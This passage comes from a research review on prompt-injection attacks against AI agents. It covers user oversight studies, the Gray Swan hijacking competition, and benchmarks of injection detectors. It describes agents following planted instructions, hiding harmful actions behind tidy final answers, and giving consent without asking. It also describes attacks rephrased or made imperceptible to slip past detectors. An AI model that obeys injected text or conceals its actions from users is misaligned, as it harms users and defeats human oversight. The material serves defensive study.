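Tang and colleagues first tested six agents on 16 types of dark pattern. The agents often failed to recognise the manipulation, and even when they mentioned it in their written reasoning, they tended to prioritise finishing the task. One agent, built on GPT-4o, wrongly concluded that it had to accept personalised advertising to subscribe to a content creator, and it gave the user's consent without asking.

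In the second phase, each participant did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent. They could watch the agent, take over, and then let it continue. When people worked alone, they fell for dark patterns mainly through habit and mental shortcuts. Oversight helped the agent avoid more of the manipulation, but the pairs still fell for some designs. Supervision also narrowed people's attention and increased their mental load.

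Participants could see the manipulative designs in the interface, so hidden content doesn't explain these failures. But the experiment didn't include planted instructions, whose effects may be easier to notice than a dark pattern. People have clicked through consent boxes for years and may barely register another one, while an agent that suddenly opens the bank's website would be harder to overlook.

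Dissanayake and colleagues tested something closer to an attack with no visible sign. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a visible defect, which made the built-in checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code, test it or question the agent before handing it over.

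They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. Participants rarely failed for lack of activity:

| Stage reached in silent-defect tasks | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects outside this sequence, for the total of 28. The largest drop comes after the first row. Nearly everyone checked something, but many reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work, and neither was likely to expose the problem. In five tasks, participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but didn't recognise what it meant.

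Participants were also about as confident, on average, when they had failed to fix the defect as when they had fixed it. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unresolved defect (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. If attacks have the same effect, a company will learn very little by asking users whether they are sure that nothing went wrong.

Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came straight after a visible one, but in only 1 of 11 (9%) when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. If the drop is real, user vigilance is a weak safeguard, because people using a mostly reliable agent will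 often see several successes in a row before a failure.

Two other results are relevant to who might notice an attack. Participants with advanced Python skills fixed 57.1% of silent defects, compared with 16.7% for beginners, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. After participants saw the results of their first three solutions, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks led them to the defect. The comparison can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. If feedback caused the improvement, users facing attacks are at a disadvantage, because usually nobody tells them which attacks they missed.

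Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on the others. Part of that difference is probably time spent repairing defects after finding them, so it does not by itself show that users would find more defects if they slowed down.

The 39% is also not a general estimate of how often people notice problems. Dissanayake and colleagues planted programming errors, not attacks, and the share that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. Someone watching an agent handle their savings would presumably try harder. But the participants were effectively told to check the agent's work, and that person may not be.

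In a third experiment, reported in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants use four oversight strategies on the live web. The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users encountered more reliably than it affected their ability to correct those actions. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but not with an equally strong improvement in stopping those that still occurred.

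That fits what happened with the silent defects, where people sometimes saw the evidence and didn't act on it. From participants' comments, Chen and colleagues concluded that whether people intervened depended partly on whether a risky moment looked like it needed a decision. They studied problematic actions in general and didn't report a rate for attacks, but an attack that looks like a routine step is the kind a user would let pass.

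Asking the user to approve more steps may not help. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending too many decisions to a tired reviewer can reduce safety.

Surveys of users also miss failures that the users didn't notice. Someone whose agent forwarded a file without their knowledge would answer that this had never happened to them. This may partly explain why, in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people who thought a type of failure was plausible but hadn't experienced it rated it as less noticeable than did people who had experienced it.

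### Why some answers reveal the attack

A user who misses the harmful step, whether or not they were watching, still gets a final answer. Lee and colleagues, whose measure of covert success appeared in the previous section, studied how answers that mention an injected action differ from those that don't. They examined 2,087 runs in which an existing attack had succeeded and recorded what the agent did after carrying out the injected task.

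The order of the agent's steps affected whether its answer revealed the attack. In 70.92% of the overt successes, where the answer did reveal it, the agent went straight from the injected task to its final answer. In 67.70% of the covert ones, it returned to the user's task first. Lee and colleagues explain that agents of this type tend to describe whatever they did last. An agent that has just sent money to a stranger mentions the payment, while one that has since added up the user's March spending reports the total.

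If this explanation is right, an agent can hide an attack without intending to deceive, just by giving an incomplete summary. A longer task might also hide an injection better, since more ordinary work would usually follow it. But roughly three in ten runs of each kind didn't fit the pattern, so the order of steps can't be the only factor.

Users may not notice even an overt success. Lee and colleagues counted an answer as overt if it mentioned something the injection had introduced, such as an unfamiliar account number, or described an action outside the user's task. A single account number in a long paragraph would qualify. The covert rate therefore counts only attacks that left no sign in the answer, and the true rate of unnoticed attacks is probably higher, at least among users who read only the answer.

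### The Gray Swan competition

The largest test of concealment was a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI security institutes. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) announced the results in March. Over three weeks, 464 participants tried to hijack agents built on 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

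Dziemian and colleagues built 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools such as email or shopping functions; in 15, it worked on code; and in eight, it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario had an ordinary user request, one place where the attacker could insert text, and a harmful action the attacker wanted the agent to take. In one, the user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The attacker wanted the agent to post a one-star review and tell the user that it had posted the five-star one.

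A program and a language model judged whether each attempt had succeeded. The program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, for example by comparing its tool calls with the one the attacker wanted. The language model scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with a threshold of 7 on each. One criterion was always concealment, and others tested whether the agent had actively misled the user, as in the review scenario.

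Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, seven used only the check on the action, and two used only the judge of the final answer. In the seven with only the action check, an attack could succeed without concealing anything. Dziemian and colleagues excluded four scenarios from a pilot round from their main analysis, which covers the other 37.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. After removing duplicates, the organisers had 271,588 conversations in which someone tried an attack. Participants saw the agent's response before choosing whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted 67,634. The published rates divide successes by all conversations, which gives 3.2% across the competition. Dividing by submissions instead would give 12.8%.

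Both figures are correct, but the lower one includes every half-formed idea that a participant tried and abandoned, while the higher one covers only the attempts that participants thought worth judging.

### How often harm came with concealment

The results also allow a rough split between causing harm and hiding it. Agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those cases they also passed the judge of the final answer. The two figures multiply to the overall success rate:

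0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 0.085

This supports reading the 16% as a share of all attempts and the 53% as a share of the attempts that caused harm. If so, another 7.5% of attempts led to the harmful action but failed on the final answer. The 8.5% success rate excludes these, although the user would have suffered the same harm.

Dividing the overall rate by the share that passed the second judge gives an estimate of the harmful-action rate for the three Claude models as well:

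| Model | Overall success | Passed the final-answer judge, given harm | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | about 53% | about 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | about 3.1% (calculated) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | about 2.7% (calculated) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | about 2.1% (calculated) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 times as vulnerable as Claude Opus 4.5, measured by overall attack success. It took the harmful action about eight times as often, and when it did, its final answer passed a little over twice as often. Most of the gap comes from how often each agent resisted the instruction, but a substantial part comes from what the agent told the user afterwards.

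The two abilities don't always go together. Within the Claude family, the models that resisted attacks better were also less likely to pass the second judge once they had caused harm. In Amazon's Nova family, Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better overall than Nova 1 Premier but passed both judges more often when it failed (37.8% compared with 33.2%). A company that chooses a model by attack success rate alone could have fewer incidents but hear about a smaller share of them.

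The 53% is not the share of victims who wouldn't have known about the attack. In scenarios with extra criteria, an answer could conceal the attack and still fail because it didn't mislead the user convincingly enough, which makes the figure too low as a measure of concealment. The scenarios without a judge of the final answer could make it too high.

The meaning of concealment also varied. In one coding scenario, an agent could get the highest score by openly presenting a destructive command as helpful maintenance, as long as it showed no suspicion of the instruction. Lee and colleagues would probably count that answer as overt, because it describes an action outside the user's task. An experienced programmer might realise from the answer that something had gone badly wrong, but a user who didn't understand the command would more likely believe the agent had helped.

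The title of Dziemian's announcement goes further than the evidence. The competition included no users who could have noticed the attacks. Its results do show convincingly that attackers can get agents to cause harm and then give an answer that another model judges free of warning signs.

### How far the competition's rates carry over

The attackers had advantages that a criminal usually wouldn't. They saw the whole conversation before their text went in, and they knew exactly which action they needed the agent to take. Some providers also switched off the filters that normally protect their models, at the organisers' request. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks.

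That holds for the competition as a whole, but not for a well-prepared attacker. The rates average over failed experiments and participants of very different skill. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. An attacker can experiment in private and then send only the attacks that worked.

In a second experiment, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the attack success rate in the competition was 8.5%. Another 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba, and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. Some attacks were rerun on the model they had originally succeeded on, which raises these figures, but an attacker who tests on the model the victim uses has the same advantage.

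Attacks transferred much better from strong models to weak ones than the reverse. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a victim's agent uses therefore has good reason to develop attacks against the most resistant model available. In the most extreme case, 63 nearly identical attacks worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

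Whether an attack succeeded also depended partly on chance. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated a successful attack on the same model, it often failed. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to compromise, worked again at least half the time. A user or investigator who replays a suspicious email and sees the agent behave correctly therefore can't conclude that the email was harmless.

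The competition gave each attack one turn. The attacker inserted the text, the agent responded (possibly with several tool calls), and the scenario ended. Participants could revise their text and start again, but they couldn't build on the agent's response within the same conversation. The results therefore don't show whether an attack spread over several turns would have been easier or harder for a user to notice.

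The eight computer-use scenarios are the most relevant to multimodal agents. Their overall attack success rate was 3.13%, between 4.82% for tool use and 2.51% for coding. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more vulnerable when it worked from screenshots, with an attack success rate of 16.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 was also more vulnerable there than with tools, at 1.1% compared with 0.6%, although both rates are low. Three of the 13 models couldn't process images and were not tested in these scenarios, so the averages for the different settings don't cover the same models.

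The models in the competition date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. In the repeat experiment, 16% of the collected attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which the organisers added only for that experiment. This was about a third of the rate for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the improvement may be due to the test itself, because participants had been able to develop attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro but not against Gemini 3 Pro. The headline of Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) also suggests an improvement in a later Claude model. Gray Swan plans to repeat the competition regularly with new scenarios and models. Whether newer agents are also more open about the attacks that still succeed will remain unclear until a later round reports both judges' results for current models.

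### Can users read the log instead?

The bookkeeper could find the forwarded bank statement in the agent's log. This is a serious objection to measuring concealment by the final answer alone, and the studies of people reviewing logs only partly answer it.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 12 people each. In the first, participants could watch the browser live, read a written account of every step, view screenshots and intervene at any time. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts at the three set tasks ended with a wrong result. Participants found the logs long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing the key point.

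In one of those errors, the log itself was wrong. A participant's pizza order ended up with unwanted side dishes. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

The second study tried three ways of condensing the log, and the third tested a new interface based on the results. It listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among participants, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. With the new interface, participants took less time to find errors (g = −0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were much more confident that the agent was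 right (g = 0.85).

With only 12 participants, the third study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The increase in misplaced confidence is harder to dismiss, and it matches the results for silent defects. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An injection that fits the agent's current task would also leave a process that looks reasonable.

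Adding detail to a log can make oversight worse. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* cites an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which long reasoning traces could impair users' performance and left them poor judges of how well they had done. *Babysitting AI Agents* similarly concludes that making an agent's actions visible doesn't ensure effective oversight. It recommends that interfaces show how the agent's current behaviour relates to what the user asked for. In the bookkeeper's case, the interface would show a label such as "not needed for the summary" beside the forwarded statement.

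These studies tested mistakes rather than attacks, and they are probably too pessimistic about whether users would notice some attacks. Many of an agent's mistakes leave little trace. When participants asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, the agent usually went wrong by not scrolling down to a relevant section. A log doesn't list what an agent failed to do, but the forwarded bank statement would appear there as its own line.

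By the same reasoning, logs should be least useful for detecting attacks that make an agent omit something. In the deadline email example, the log would show only that the agent opened messages and marked them as read, which is what the user expected.

The user also needs a reason to open the log. People look more closely for a while after a visible failure, but after a successful, well-concealed attack they see a finished task and a tidy summary. Logs are therefore more useful for investigating a suspected problem than for routinely discovering one.

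Even a log can mislead users if the agent wrote it. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures. An attack that distorts the agent's final answer could distort its log too. A record made by the software that carries out the actions is better to check because it doesn't depend on the agent's account.

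## Attacks that automated detectors miss

Since the bookkeeper might not notice the newsletter, the operator can have a program check it before the agent reads it. This requires no change to the agent, and the program applies the same test to every email. But it can only catch attacks that differ from ordinary content in some way it measures, and the stealthiest attacks differ very little.

### How detectors reach a verdict

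The simplest way to detect an attack is to ask a language model whether the input contains one. PromptArmor, for example, asks GPT-4o whether a piece of text contains an instruction meant to manipulate an AI agent. The same method works on screenshots if the model accepts images. It needs no training, but the answer depends on how the question defines an attack, and large models can be slow. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o took 14.5 seconds per screenshot.

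Known-answer detection also prompts a model. It gives the model a secret random string and asks it to repeat the string while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model doesn't return the string, it has probably followed an instruction in the text. The test only shows whether the text can steer the detector's own model, which may respond differently from the agent's.

Some detectors first convert the input into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts or pictures near one another. A simple classifier then turns the numbers into a probability:

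p(attack) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the embedding, and training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. The method is very fast, but it works only if new attacks fall on the same side of the boundary as those in the training examples.

Fine-tuning adjusts the model itself. Developers continue training an existing model on labelled examples of attacks and harmless items until it can classify new items directly. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a detector of this kind. DataSentinel combines fine-tuning with known-answer detection, training its model against a simulated attacker that tries to evade it.

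JailGuard uses a different idea for images. It makes several slightly altered copies of a picture, has a model describe each one, and compares the responses. Hostile changes to pixels are often fragile, so a small alteration can break them and change the description, while descriptions of an ordinary photograph should stay much the same. JailGuard measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions P and Q:

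D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i))

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

An operator can also run several detectors and block anything that any of them flags. This catches every attack that at least one detector recognises, but it also produces all their false alarms. Requiring a majority to agree removes most false alarms but misses any attack that only one detector recognises.

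### What twelve detectors caught

Liu and colleagues tested ten individual detectors and two combinations on attacks against web agents. Their benchmark, WAInjectBench, has 991 malicious and 2,707 harmless text segments, and 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images. Human annotators found explicit instructions in 601 of the malicious text segments. The other 390 can mislead an agent without giving it explicit instructions.

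The table shows how often at least one of the five text detectors flagged a malicious segment:

| Malicious text | Segments | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **With an explicit instruction** | | |
| Web interface text, except pop-ups | 176 | 99% |
| Emails and messages | 31 | 71% |
| Comments and issue reports | 84 | 61% |
| Image captions | 94 | 40% |
| Pop-ups | 216 | 1% |
| **Without an explicit instruction** | | |
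| Image captions | 204 | 8% |
| Web interface text | 186 | 0% |

The combined detectors caught only 17 of the 390 segments without an explicit instruction, or about 4%. They caught 48% of the segments with one, or 74% if pop-ups are excluded. Liu and colleagues think the pop-ups went undetected because other text obscured their instructions.

The image results need to be read beside the false alarms. Again, an image counts as flagged if any of the five individual image detectors flagged it:

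| Images | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots with visible changes | 84–100% | 16.8% |
| Screenshots with imperceptible changes | 12.0–12.8% | 16.8% |
| Individual pictures with imperceptible changes | 28.9% | 4.4% |

The combined detectors flagged clean screenshots more often than imperceptibly altered ones, so the 12% to 13% flag rate on altered screenshots is no evidence that they noticed the alterations. The comparison isn't exact, because half of the clean screenshots had numbered boxes around clickable elements and one of the two attack sets had none. For individual pictures, the detectors flagged 28.9% of the attacks and 4.4% of the clean images, which suggests that they picked up something, though they still missed most of the attacks.

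GPT-4o, the most useful of the five detectors, caught 75% to 94% of the visibly changed screenshots on its own, depending on the attack, and flagged only 0.28% of clean ones. Adding the other four detectors caught some more attacks but raised the false-alarm rate about sixtyfold. But GPT-4o flagged none of the 783 screenshots with imperceptible changes.

JailGuard, which targets fragile pixel changes, did no better. It flagged 5.4% of screenshots altered by the WebInject attack and 5.0% of clean screenshots. One likely reason is that the attackers tuned their changes to the agent's model, while JailGuard compared descriptions from another model, MiniGPT-4. If the changes don't affect MiniGPT-4, its descriptions stay stable and the screenshot looks harmless to JailGuard.

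### The cues that detectors rely on

These results suggest that the detectors respond to wording that sounds like a command and to visible disruption of a page. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of wording by rewriting a set of planted comments to remove their explicit instructions but keep their intent. PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%. The benchmark's main results give 61% for the same detector on the original comments, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but it is large either way.

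More training data may improve a detector only against the kind of attack in that data. When Liu and colleagues trained the text-embedding detector on half of the planted comments, it caught 90% of the other half, up from none, but it still caught no attacks of any other kind.

Detection depends on an attack's surroundings as much as its wording. *Passing the Test You Trained On* compares 15 detectors on three benchmarks, with the false alarm rate fixed at 1%. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, a collection of attacks planted in emails, tables and code answers. The detector caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, where they appear in the output of an agent's tools.

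PIGuard's training data also contained most of the attack instructions from a third collection, but only as short standalone prompts. When the instructions appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those in its training data and 55.8% of the rest. The training data for another detector, Horizon-Labs, resembled an agent's inputs but included nothing from the benchmarks. Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in the other agent benchmark, but only 37.7% of those in BIPIA.

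The BIPIA attacks that were hardest to detect were requests for a harmless task unrelated to what the user had asked for. PIGuard was the only approach that caught more than 39% of them. The extra quadratic equation in Howard's quiz was similar, because nothing about the request itself looked dangerous.

Some newer detectors use more context. *WebSentinel* (2026) extracts suspicious segments and checks each against the rest of the page, while *WARD* (2026) reads the screenshot and HTML together with the user's instruction. But adding context doesn't always help. When *Passing the Test You Trained On* supplied the user's request to a small detector called Sheltron, its detection rate on AgentDojo fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, and false alarms rose. Sheltron's documentation doesn't cover this use, so the result may not apply to detectors designed to take the user's request as input.

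### Quieter attacks can be weaker and still more dangerous

WAInjectBench's low detection rates might be out of date because the benchmark relies on older models, including GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5. Newer detectors do better on some attacks but show a similar pattern.

*DIBench* (Hu, Mo et al., 2026) studies attacks on phone agents that choose among items such as products or hotels. The attacker wants the agent to pick a particular item, so a successful attack looks to the user like an ordinary completed selection. Working from screenshots, a detector built on the open model Qwen3-VL-32B caught 97.0% and 99.7% of two conspicuous kinds of attack, but only 18.2% and 21.2% of two less conspicuous kinds. Giving the detector the agent's planning notes as well made detection worse for every kind of attack.

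The less conspicuous attacks also influenced the agents less. Averaged over eight combinations of agent and model, the kind that the detector caught least often steered the choice in about 15% of runs, compared with about 42% for the kind it caught most often. If detection and success are independent, the shares that both succeed and escape the detector are:

less conspicuous: 0.15 × (1 − 0.182) ≈ 12%

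conspicuous: 0.42 × (1 − 0.997) ≈ 0.1%

The conspicuous attack is almost three times as effective as the quieter one when there is no detector, but with this detector the quieter attack is about a hundred times as effective as the conspicuous one. The exact ratio depends on the independence assumption and on a very small miss rate, but the quieter attack would still be more effective even if the detector missed 10% of the conspicuous attacks. An operator who tests a detector only on the attacks that work best against an unprotected agent could therefore miss the main remaining threat.

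For imperceptible changes, the newer evidence is mixed. Du and colleagues' detector, SnapGuard, combines a search for suspicious text with a measure of how much detail varies across a screenshot:

φ(x) = mean(g²) − (mean(g))²

Here g is the size of the change in brightness around each pixel. SnapGuard treats an unusually low φ as suspicious because Du and colleagues found that malicious content tends to reduce local variation. It flagged 53% of the WebInject screenshots and 14% of clean ones, so it seems to detect some trace of that attack. But it flagged only 13% of screenshots containing a subtly altered product picture, which is no better than its false-alarm rate.

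*MPIDetector* (2026) reports a much higher figure. Using Gemini 2.0 Flash, it flagged 499 of 500 WebInject screenshots and none of 500 harmless images. But the harmless images came from Yoga-82, a collection of pictures of yoga poses, and other public image sets, not from clean copies of the attacked pages. A detector could do well on this test partly by distinguishing web pages from yoga pictures. Showing that it detects the attack itself requires testing it on the same page with and without the alteration.

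### Current models on injections from live websites

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides that kind of comparison for text injections. Its benchmark contains 38,675 pairs, each consisting of an attacked page and a clean copy. Of these, 32,187 contain injections that a deployed browser agent encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. The rest come from an earlier benchmark, BrowseSafe. *BrowseSafe++* kept each injection's text but rewrote private material on the page around it.

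Every page comes as HTML, an accessibility tree, a screenshot, and Markdown (a simplified text format). The team tested 16 existing models on the text views of 9,175 pairs. Each model received one view of a page and a description of what counts as an attack, but not the user's task.

Chen and colleagues also trained two small detectors, one for text and one for screenshots, together called BrowseSafe-Guard. For each pair of pages, training rewarded the detector for classifying both correctly and for scoring the attacked page higher than its clean copy. Because the two pages share a topic and layout, the detector can't succeed by learning which kinds of site tend to contain attacks.

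The benchmark's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are real) with the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

A perfect detector scores 100 when F1 is written as a percentage. The table gives F1 first and the false-alarm rate in brackets:

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
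| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 (1.4%) | 93.3 (7.4%) | 93.0 (5.8%) | 93.3 (6.1%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 (14.3%) | 91.3 (15.1%) | 91.6 (13.8%) | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 (4.0%) | 84.9 (3.8%) | 84.4 (4.8%) | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 80.0 (45.9%) | 79.5 (33.3%) | 83.2 (26.4%) | 78.7 (28.1%) |

The two strongest general models here differ in an important way that F1 doesn't show. The published scores imply that GPT-6 Astra caught about 96% to 97% of attacks, while Claude Opus 5.5 caught roughly 77% to 80%. But GPT-6 Astra also flagged about one clean page in seven, compared with about one in 25 for Opus 5.5. An operator who sends flagged pages for a second check might prefer GPT-6 Astra, while one who blocks them would probably find its false alarms intolerable. Attacks are rare in ordinary browsing, so both models' precision would be far lower there than in the test, where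 half of the pages contain an attack.

Alerts can be hard to count when a detector refuses to classify some pages. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 42% of attacked HTML pages and 18% of clean ones. Its false-alarm rate on HTML is 23.6% if refusals count as alerts and 6.5% if refused pages are excluded.

BrowseSafe-Guard has the best scores in every view, and the text detector costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $18.95 or more for the frontier models. Its advantage may be smaller on other data, because it was trained on 29,500 pairs produced by the same process as the test data. PIGuard also did very well on inputs that resembled its training data. Pairing the pages removes differences in topic, but it could leave traces of how the injection was inserted, which a trained detector might learn.

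The choice of view affects which attacks a detector catches, even when all the views contain the same injection. On Markdown, detection fell by about 14 to 16 percentage points for three less direct types of attack, but by four points for attacks that openly told the agent to ignore its instructions. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single view and 87.7% when an alert in any one of the three text views was enough to flag an attack. Checking all three would also add false alarms.

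Screenshots hurt some models' performance much more than others'. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 fell from 78.4 in its best text view to 37.5 on screenshots, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's fell by less than five points. Chen and colleagues tested only smaller general models on screenshots, so their results don't show how well GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5 would do. The screenshots also contain text injections that appear in every other view, not imperceptible pixel changes, so even BrowseSafe-Guard's score of 93.3 doesn't contradict WAInjectBench's finding about invisible alterations.

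### The attacks missing from the data

Injections from live websites are much better evidence of what agents encounter than invented ones, but Chen and colleagues used detectors to find them. They kept every page that the browser agent's classifier had flagged and a sample of pages that matched one of 25 text patterns. Their benchmark therefore could not include any attack that both the classifier and the patterns missed.

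Next, three models each voted twice on whether a page contained an injection, and only pages with at least four yes votes out of six stayed in the collection. This cut the collection from about 1.09 million pages to 58,036. It was a sensible way to remove false alarms, but it would also have removed real attacks that current models can't recognise. One of the three judges was GPT-5.5, which Chen and colleagues then tested as a detector. Its detection rate, and probably those of similar models, may look better as a result.

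The team also required each injection to appear in all four views. If it didn't, they moved it to another part of the page and tried again, and they dropped the pair after three failed attempts. This makes the views comparable, but it excludes attacks that can stay hidden from a user because they appear in only some views. The test rules out instructions that exist only in an image's pixels, and it rules out text that exists only in the HTML unless the team moved it somewhere visible. About 3% of the attacked pages still have labels such as "hidden text" or "HTML comment", though some of these labels may describe where the injection was before the team moved it.

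Chen and colleagues classify 37,095 injections in the final collection as explicit, 1,182 as indirect and 398 as stealthy, so about 1% are stealthy. This may mean that most real attackers don't try to disguise their attacks, which would fit the earlier finding that attackers often don't need stealth. It may also mean that the classifier and patterns mainly pick up direct attacks. The data fit both explanations, and having people carefully inspect a random sample of unflagged pages would help distinguish them.

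In the benchmark's adaptive test, an attack succeeded if it achieved the attacker's goal at least once in up to 64 attempts on a task. The original injections succeeded on the first attempt in 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks, depending on the agent. Adapted attacks succeeded in 30.7% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% against GPT-5.5, and 78.8% to 95.4% against the other five agents.

When BrowseSafe-Guard screened pages for an agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections. However, it reduced the success rate of adapted attacks only from 93.6% to 84.2%. Nearly all the successes, 848 of 862, came on pages that the detector had passed. The detector also slowed attackers down. After eight attempts, they had succeeded in 60.4% of tasks with it and 78.9% without it. This delay is useful if an operator can notice and stop repeated attempts, but much less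 useful if the attacker can practise on a private copy.

The user might not notice these attacks either. In 182 of the 194 cases where an attack changed something in the protected agent's workspace, the agent also completed the user's task.

### Recognising an injection and following it anyway

When a detector misses attacks, developers may rely on the agent's own model instead, especially if that model is good at identifying injections. Chen and colleagues tested this approach by giving 15 models the same attacked pages and asking them, in separate settings, to say whether the page contained an injection or to carry out the user's task.

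Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of the pages with valid results in both settings. The rate was 15.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, 12.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, 2.0% for GPT-5.5 and 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 are both strong detectors, but they behaved very differently in this test when given a task.

The 19.7% measures susceptibility to an injected instruction, not the share of pages on which a user would suffer harm. The judge, another language model, counted an agent as having followed the instruction if it moved towards it at all, including by attempting an action or changing the answer's tone or format. The agents also had instructions to finish everything without pausing for confirmation, and their actions were simulated. The stricter adaptive test counted only cases where the attacker's goal was met, which the original injections achieved against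 Sonnet 5 in about 2% of tasks.

Across all 15 models, 74% of the injections that a model followed were on pages the same model had flagged. The models flagged about 78% of attacked pages on average, calculated from their published scores, so the pages where a model followed the injection were about as likely to be flagged as attacked pages in general. The comparison is rough because it pools very different models. Still, if recognising an injection reliably protected an agent, far fewer of the followed injections should have been on flagged pages.

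One explanation is that the agent doesn't check for manipulation during a task, because only the detection prompt tells it to. But a model can also notice an attack during a task and continue. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 turns in which an internal signal correctly showed that Qwen3-8B had encountered an injection. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

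*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, early layers already contained enough information to distinguish attacks from harmless queries, but intervening on those layers almost never changed whether the model complied. Interventions began to affect compliance only from about layer 19. Recognition and the decision to obey therefore seem to form at different stages. The attacks came from users of a customer-service chatbot, so the same separation may not hold for every web agent.

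Detectors that read a model's internal activity also perform differently on successful and failed attacks. Gupta and Tembey compared five methods on 2,000 attacks, scoring the two groups separately. On one Qwen model, a method trained to detect the presence of an injection had an AUROC of 0.90 for failed attacks but only 0.64 for successful ones. A method that measured how far the model's attention moved away from the user's instruction was better at detecting successful attacks, with an AUROC of 0.95 compared with 0.69 for failed ones. Each method also did better on the same group of attacks when tested on a Gemma model.

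A detector could thus have a good average score and still be poor at catching the attacks that work. Measuring attention partly avoids this problem because an injection has to influence the answer to succeed, however ordinary it looks. But this method requires access to the model's internal computation, which a company using someone else's model through an online service usually doesn't have.

An agent can also ignore an injection without recognising it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes cases where an instruction may fail because it doesn't fit the agent's current task. A bookkeeper's agent that ignores an injected request to book a flight may still obey one to mark an email as read, so its resistance to the first is weak evidence that it would resist the second.

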